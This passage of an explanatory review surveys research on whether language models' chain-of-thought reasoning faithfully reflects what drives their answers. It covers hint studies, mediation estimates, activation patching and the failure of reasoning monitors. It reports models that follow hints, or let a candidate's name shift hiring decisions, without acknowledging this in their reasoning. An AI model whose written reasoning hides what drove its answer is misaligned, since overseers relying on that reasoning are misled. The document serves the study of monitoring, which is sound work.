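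They then measured how much the hint raised the probability of the suggested answer directly and how much it did so indirectly, through the reasoning, using reasoning that didn't mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and dataset. The direct effect was often similar in size, though it was larger for Gemma-3-4B on two datasets and smaller for Llama-3-8B on two. The direct effect was usually larger with the metadata hint, and the indirect effect was usually larger with the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the metadata hint reveals the answer so plainly that the model can adopt it and justify it afterwards, whereas the squares influence the answer more through the reasoning.

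In one of their examples, a hint affects the answer through reasoning text that never mentions it. The model was asked whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, it argued that mercury's high viscosity would hold the coin back, and answered no. When the hint said that a professor favoured yes, the model argued that mercury's low viscosity would let the flowing metal carry the coin along. Comparing this reasoning with the hint would find nothing, since they share no content, but comparing it with the reasoning written without the hint would show that the argument had reversed.

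Reasoning can also pass on a hint by leaving things out. In several tests, reasoning written with a hint in the prompt lowered the probability of the other options more clearly than it raised that of the suggested one. In a question about fossilised wood, for example, the reasoning no longer discussed glaciers or grasslands when the prompt included the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava repeated part of the study with two larger models. Llama-3.3-70B again showed indirect effects. For Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect under the metadata hint was negative on both datasets, so the reasoning the model wrote with the hint made the suggested answer less likely. The same could happen in the commuter example if the model's reasoning dismissed the late buses while the history directly made the train a more likely answer.

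An indirect effect doesn't show which part of the text influenced the answer. Most of the example texts in the paper end by naming the chosen option. If a text like that goes into a prompt without the hint, the model may just follow the text's last sentence, regardless of the reasons before it.

#### A gradual push

Macar and colleagues dealt with that problem by adding the reasoning to a prompt one sentence at a time. They chose 40 questions on which a professor's wrong suggestion made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the suggested answer. For each question, they selected one piece of reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the professor. They put its first sentence into a prompt without the professor's suggestion and let the model continue 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on.

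The share of runs that ended in the suggested answer usually rose gradually over the reasoning text, with no single decisive sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The model wrote "Wait", which often signals a change of mind, 30% less frequently when it had a hint.

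Some of the rise comes from how the texts were selected, because any reasoning that ended in a given answer will tend to lead there again. Isolating the hint's contribution would require comparing these texts with unhinted ones that reached the same answer. But the gradual rise shows that the final sentence wasn't solely responsible.

They found something similar in job applications, which are closer to a role profile. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. The résumé stayed the same, but the name varied to suggest a Black or white woman or man. Models virtually never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason in such tasks, but the name shifted which points the model raised about the résumé, and some of those points affected the decision. For example, remarks that the candidate was overqualified strongly favoured rejection. A similarity score would link this reasoning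 to the résumé but not to the name, even where the name had determined which parts of the résumé came up.

### Other tests of unmentioned hints

Zaman and Srivastava also applied two other measures to reasoning that a judge had classified as not acknowledging the hint. The first replaces the whole text with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning was needed to reach it. On OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the answer changed in these cases:

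| Model | Professor | Metadata | Black squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 of 233 (15%) | 39 of 484 (8%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 of 54 (30%) | 13 of 36 (36%) | 21 of 39 (54%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15 of 120 (13%) | 1 of 471 (0.2%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Qwen-3-32B | 31 of 55 (56%) | 36 of 146 (25%) | 47 of 65 (72%) |

The table leaves out Llama-3-8B, which often wrote no usable reasoning when given a hint. As in the mediation estimates, reasoning mattered most with the black squares and, for most models, least with the metadata. In many of the other cases, the model gave the suggested answer without any reasoning that led to it.

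The second measure retrains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time. The reasoning passes if forgetting any one step changes the answer. Llama-3.2-3B's reasoning passed in 32 of 34 cases with the professor hint on OpenbookQA, while Gemma-3-4B's passed in none of 83 cases on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. However, the test uses the answer the model gives without writing any reasoning, so it can show that the knowledge expressed in a step supports the answer, but not that the answer depended on the written step.

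Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. They drew 128 samples per question and, among those that gave the suggested answer, estimated the chance that at least one of k would acknowledge the hint:

faithful@k = average over questions of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of samples with the suggested answer, c is the number of those that acknowledge the hint, and C counts the ways of choosing k samples. With 16 attempts and the professor hint, the figure reached almost 90% for Gemma-3-4B and stayed below 50% for the other two small models. It hardly rose for the other hints. Zaman and Srivastava concluded that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness: the model leaves the hint out of a shortened account.

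This is their weakest argument. A model that acknowledges a hint in 10% of runs has an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts, but a reader of any one run will usually see no acknowledgement. They reply that chance alone would not produce such different curves for different hints, but it would if the underlying rates differed. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one acknowledgement in 16 attempts is less than 2%.

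Their judge was also unreliable. Its labels matched human labels in 80% of 100 cases, but it detected only 31% of the real acknowledgements. The main patterns stayed the same when the dots and forgetting tests were restricted to texts without any words from the hint.

### Text that comes after the decision

Some parts of the reasoning may affect the answer while others have no influence. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut three models' reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. They kept only cases in which reasoning had made the model much more confident. The answer often settled in a single step, which they call the *commitment boundary*. This step came after 13–23% of the text for Gemma-4-26B and 43–68% for GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the dataset. Later sentences often contained checks or doubts about the answer but hardly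 changed its probability.

They also altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer in 61% of cases when they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and removed the text after it, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary. The comparison is uneven because in the second condition the model could still read the correct numbers before the boundary.

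This complicates the AttriCoT finding that models are relatively more influenced by the prompt 50–80% of the way through their output. Many of those passages may come after the answer has settled. A late mention of the buses could then be a check that doesn't affect the answer, so a researcher should find out where the answer settles before giving late mentions extra weight. Cutting off the commuter's reasoning after each sentence and generating a short answer each time would show this.

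### Necessary reasoning that omits an input

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that an important input can affect a model's answer without passing through the reasoning text, even when the model can't answer without reasoning. For example, a model may need written steps to convert laboratory values, but take the patient's age into account directly when it gives the diagnosis.

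They measured how often an attribute must have mattered with

R = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁

where p₁₁ is the probability of a given answer when the prompt contains the attribute, and p₀₁ is the probability without it, both with reasoning. R is a lower bound on the share of those answers that the attribute influenced. For the commuter, it is (0.80 − 0.45) / 0.80, or 44%. If only 20% of the texts that led to the train presented the late buses as a reason, at least 24% of the train choices relied on the history without admitting it.

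On a difficult diagnosis task, Bürger and colleagues looked at correct answers that the model had less than a 1% chance of giving without reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these answers and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never acknowledged either influence. The model can't have settled on these answers before it started to reason, so the omissions can't be explained by the reasoning being a justification written after the decision.

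The result also means that a high indirect effect would not show that every input reaches the answer through the reasoning text. Even if the reasoning as a whole is essential to the answer, the history may affect the answer directly while fares and journey times affect it through the text.

### Activation patching

Unlike these tests, which all change text, *activation patching* changes the model's internal activations. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies the activations at chosen positions and layers from one run into the other, and lets the model finish its computation. If the answer changes, the copied activations carried information that affected it. The method requires access to the model's weights.

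#### The CoT Mediation Index

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues used patching in *Bypassing the Rationale* to test whether models depend on the activations at the reasoning tokens. For each layer, they:

1. Run the model on a prompt with reasoning and on one without it.
2. Replace the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from the run without reasoning, and measure how far the log-probability of a reference answer falls. This is the CoT drop.
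3. Do the same at an equal number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning, and average over several draws. This is the control drop.

The CoT Mediation Index (CMI) of the layer is

CMI = max(0, CoT drop − control drop) / (CoT drop + control drop)

The index counts negative drops as zero. It is zero if the two drops add up to less than 0.0001, and its denominator is never below 0.001, so tiny differences don't produce large scores. A CoT drop of 0.6 and a control drop of 0.2 give an index of 0.5. The control is important because patching disturbs the model wherever it is done.

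The researchers averaged the index over layers for 11 models on 20 questions from StrategyQA. Some of the results were:

| Model | Mean CMI | Share of layers with an index above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.1230 | 27.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 8.2% |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.0137 | 1.9% |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 0.1% |
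| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | 0.0% |

Larger models did not score higher. The researchers suggest that training for reasoning matters more than size, since Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored well above the much larger phi-4. The results for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.

It would be a mistake to conclude that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B ignore their reasoning. In the file-moving experiment by Mouseli and Moayedi, Qwen3-8B's action depended almost entirely on its written reasoning. Several features of the index can explain a score near zero:

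- *Information moves.* A model can read the reasoning in early layers and copy what it needs to other positions. Patching the reasoning tokens in a later layer then has no effect, even though the text influenced the answer. The researchers point this out themselves.
- *The average covers all layers.* If the model uses the reasoning in only one layer out of 36, even a perfect index of 1 in that layer gives a mean of 0.028.
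- *The control can cancel a real effect.* If patching the reasoning and patching random tokens of the question both lower the log-probability by 0.5, the index is zero.

The researchers also patched text that the models hadn't written. On StrategyQA, the "reasoning" was facts, sub-questions and evidence supplied with the dataset. On ten questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the index was almost always zero. But those prompts contained only the instruction to think step by step, so there was no reasoning for the model to use.

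DialoGPT-large averaged 0.014 on StrategyQA but 0.37 on 20 maths problems with worked solutions in the prompt. Scores on the maths problems ranged from 0, on five of them, to 0.87. The index therefore seems to depend at least as much on the task and the supplied text as on the model.

#### Tracing a persona inside the model

Patching can also trace the effect of a role profile. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) told a one-billion-parameter model to answer as a certain kind of student, such as a good, bad, Asian or white one. Changing the kind of student changed a single token of the prompt. The model answered multiple-choice questions without writing any reasoning.

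Poonia and Jain selected questions that the model got right with one persona and wrong with another. They copied activations from the correct run into the incorrect one and measured how much this shifted the model toward the correct answer relative to the others. The early feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and the middle attention layers, which move information between tokens, had the largest effects. In the first feed-forward layer, copying only the persona token's activations worked almost as well as copying those at every position.

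The early layers had no direct effect on the output. They seem to turn the persona word into a richer representation, which the middle layers then use. "Direct" and "indirect" refer here to steps inside the model, whereas in the commuter example they refer to whether an input affects the answer without going through the reasoning text or by going through it.

The model wrote no reasoning in this experiment, so the persona could only affect the answer directly. The effects were very small. Negative descriptions lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.0027 relative to positive ones. The study shows how a role profile can affect an answer without any text in between, but a factual quiz gives a persona little to influence, so we can't infer from it how much of a simulated commuter's choice works this way.

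#### Similarity between internal concepts

Researchers still need causal tests when they compare activations instead of words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after reasoning. They extracted the features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into components that people can often interpret. They scored the overlap with a cosine, a Jaccard index and a recall measure, much as one would score the overlap between two texts.

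They also found that removing the shared features lowered the probability of the answer much more than removing the same number of other features, so sharing helped to identify features that mattered. But the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the drop. When the cosine was above the median, an above-median effect was only 8% more likely than the base rate, in relative terms. Some features with large effects also had no counterpart in the written reasoning.

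The study covered only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, which excludes the cases where reasoning matters most. Its result is still a reason for caution when comparing texts. Even when the internal features that the answer depends on overlap heavily, the amount of overlap may not show how strongly the answer depends on them.

### Learning attribution from attention

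When a model computes a token, its attention heads assign weights to earlier tokens, which determine how much information each head takes from them. Using these weights to measure influence requires no extra runs, but a head can give a token a large weight without affecting the answer. Averaging the weights over all heads measures influence well for some models and badly for others.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, addressed this by learning which heads to trust. Their method, AT2, gives each source, such as a sentence, the score

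score = Σ θₕ × (attention that head h gives to the source)

where the sum runs over all the heads in all the layers. To find the coefficients θ, they took 2,000 examples, removed random parts of each prompt 32 times, and chose the values that best predicted how the probability of the response changed. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model over a text, but only once. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single run.

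The method consistently did better than average attention and gradients in tests on passages in the prompt and on the reasoning of a model with seven billion parameters. It did about as well as methods that need many removals for every new response. Coefficients from a general set of examples worked about as well as coefficients from the task itself.

For an open model, AT2 would be a strong alternative to a similarity score. Once trained, it takes almost as little compute, and it is fitted to the effects of removing inputs. But like ContextCite, it holds fixed the text the model has written so far, so its score for the history would omit any influence that passes through the reasoning.

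Different causal measures don't agree closely either. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured the influence of one sentence on another in 20 pieces of reasoning about difficult maths problems, both by resampling the text and by blocking the model's attention to the earlier sentence. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention isolates direct effects while resampling includes indirect ones. A similarity score that correlates weakly with one causal measure may therefore correlate more or less strongly with another, and researchers should choose the measure that matches their question.

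### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

These results bear on a dispute about whether reasoning text counts as interpretability at all. In a survey of 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought, Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, estimated that about a quarter treated it as a way to interpret the model. They object that an explanation must meet three conditions:

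- *Soundness.* The steps follow proper standards of reasoning.
- *Causal relevance.* The conclusion depends on the steps, so that replacing one with its opposite would change the answer.
- *Completeness.* The text discloses all the relevant causes of the conclusion.

Barez and colleagues argue that current reasoning text often fails to explain how a model reached its answer. Models omit hints that changed their answers. They also correct mistakes without saying so, for example by calculating a side of a triangle as 16 and later using the right value, 13. Barez and colleagues think this is partly due to the architecture, because a model processes information along many parallel pathways, while a text can present only one sequence of steps. They still consider the text useful for communication, but want researchers to test it with interventions before relying on it as an explanation.

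Zaman and Srivastava reply that any readable account of the model's computation has to leave things out. If the omitted hint changed the reasoning, and the reasoning changed the answer, the text was more than a justification made up afterwards. Barez and colleagues themselves mention a related view, that the written steps may be part of the computation on hard tasks.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues don't require the text to match every internal step, and they distinguish a causal chain of thought, whose steps affect the answer, from a faithful one. The mediation estimates are evidence of causal relevance, but they don't establish completeness. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the reasoning is also unsound. Given a hint, a model argued that a computer's electrical path must be unobstructed and therefore "open", but a working circuit has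 to be closed.

How much an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone checking whether an argument about mercury is correct doesn't need to hear about the professor, but someone asking which part of the prompt drove the answer does, because the professor is the part that drove it. Knowing that the reasoning is merely incomplete is therefore less reassuring in a study of prompt sections than elsewhere, since the text may be causally important and still point to the wrong section.

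### Where text comparison fits

The methods differ in what they require and what they can establish:

| Method | What the researcher needs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | Stored prompts and reasoning | What the reasoning repeats or paraphrases |
| Section removal with new reasoning | New runs | The total effect of a section on the choice |
| Swapping the reasoning | New runs in which the researcher can supply the reasoning | The direct and indirect effects |
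| Learned attention | The model's weights and a set of removal runs for training | An estimate of removal effects with the text held fixed |
| Activation patching | The model's weights | Which internal states affect the answer |

Text comparison can't establish a cause inside the model, but both sides of the dispute can use it as a description. Critics can count how often the reasoning leaves out a section that removal has shown to be influential. Defenders can compare reasoning written with and without a section to find changes that a search for mentions would miss, such as the reversed argument about mercury.

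Causal experiments can also use similarity. When Bogdan and colleagues resampled a sentence, the model sometimes wrote the same thing in other words, which revealed little about the sentence's importance. So they used embedding similarity to keep only the replacements that differed in meaning.

A score can also help researchers choose which cases to test. Suppose they have logs of 10,000 commuter decisions, and estimating the direct and indirect effects takes 400 model calls per decision. Testing every decision would take four million calls, while testing 200 would take 80,000. The 200 could include 50 decisions in which the model chose the train after a history of late buses but its reasoning hardly resembles that history, because the model may have relied on the history without mentioning it. Another 50 could be decisions in which the reasoning closely matches the history, to test whether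 the reasoning's sentences about late buses affected the choice.

They should draw the other 100 at random. The selected cases are useful for finding examples of each problem, but the random ones are needed to estimate how common the problems are and to check whether selecting by score finds them more often than chance would.
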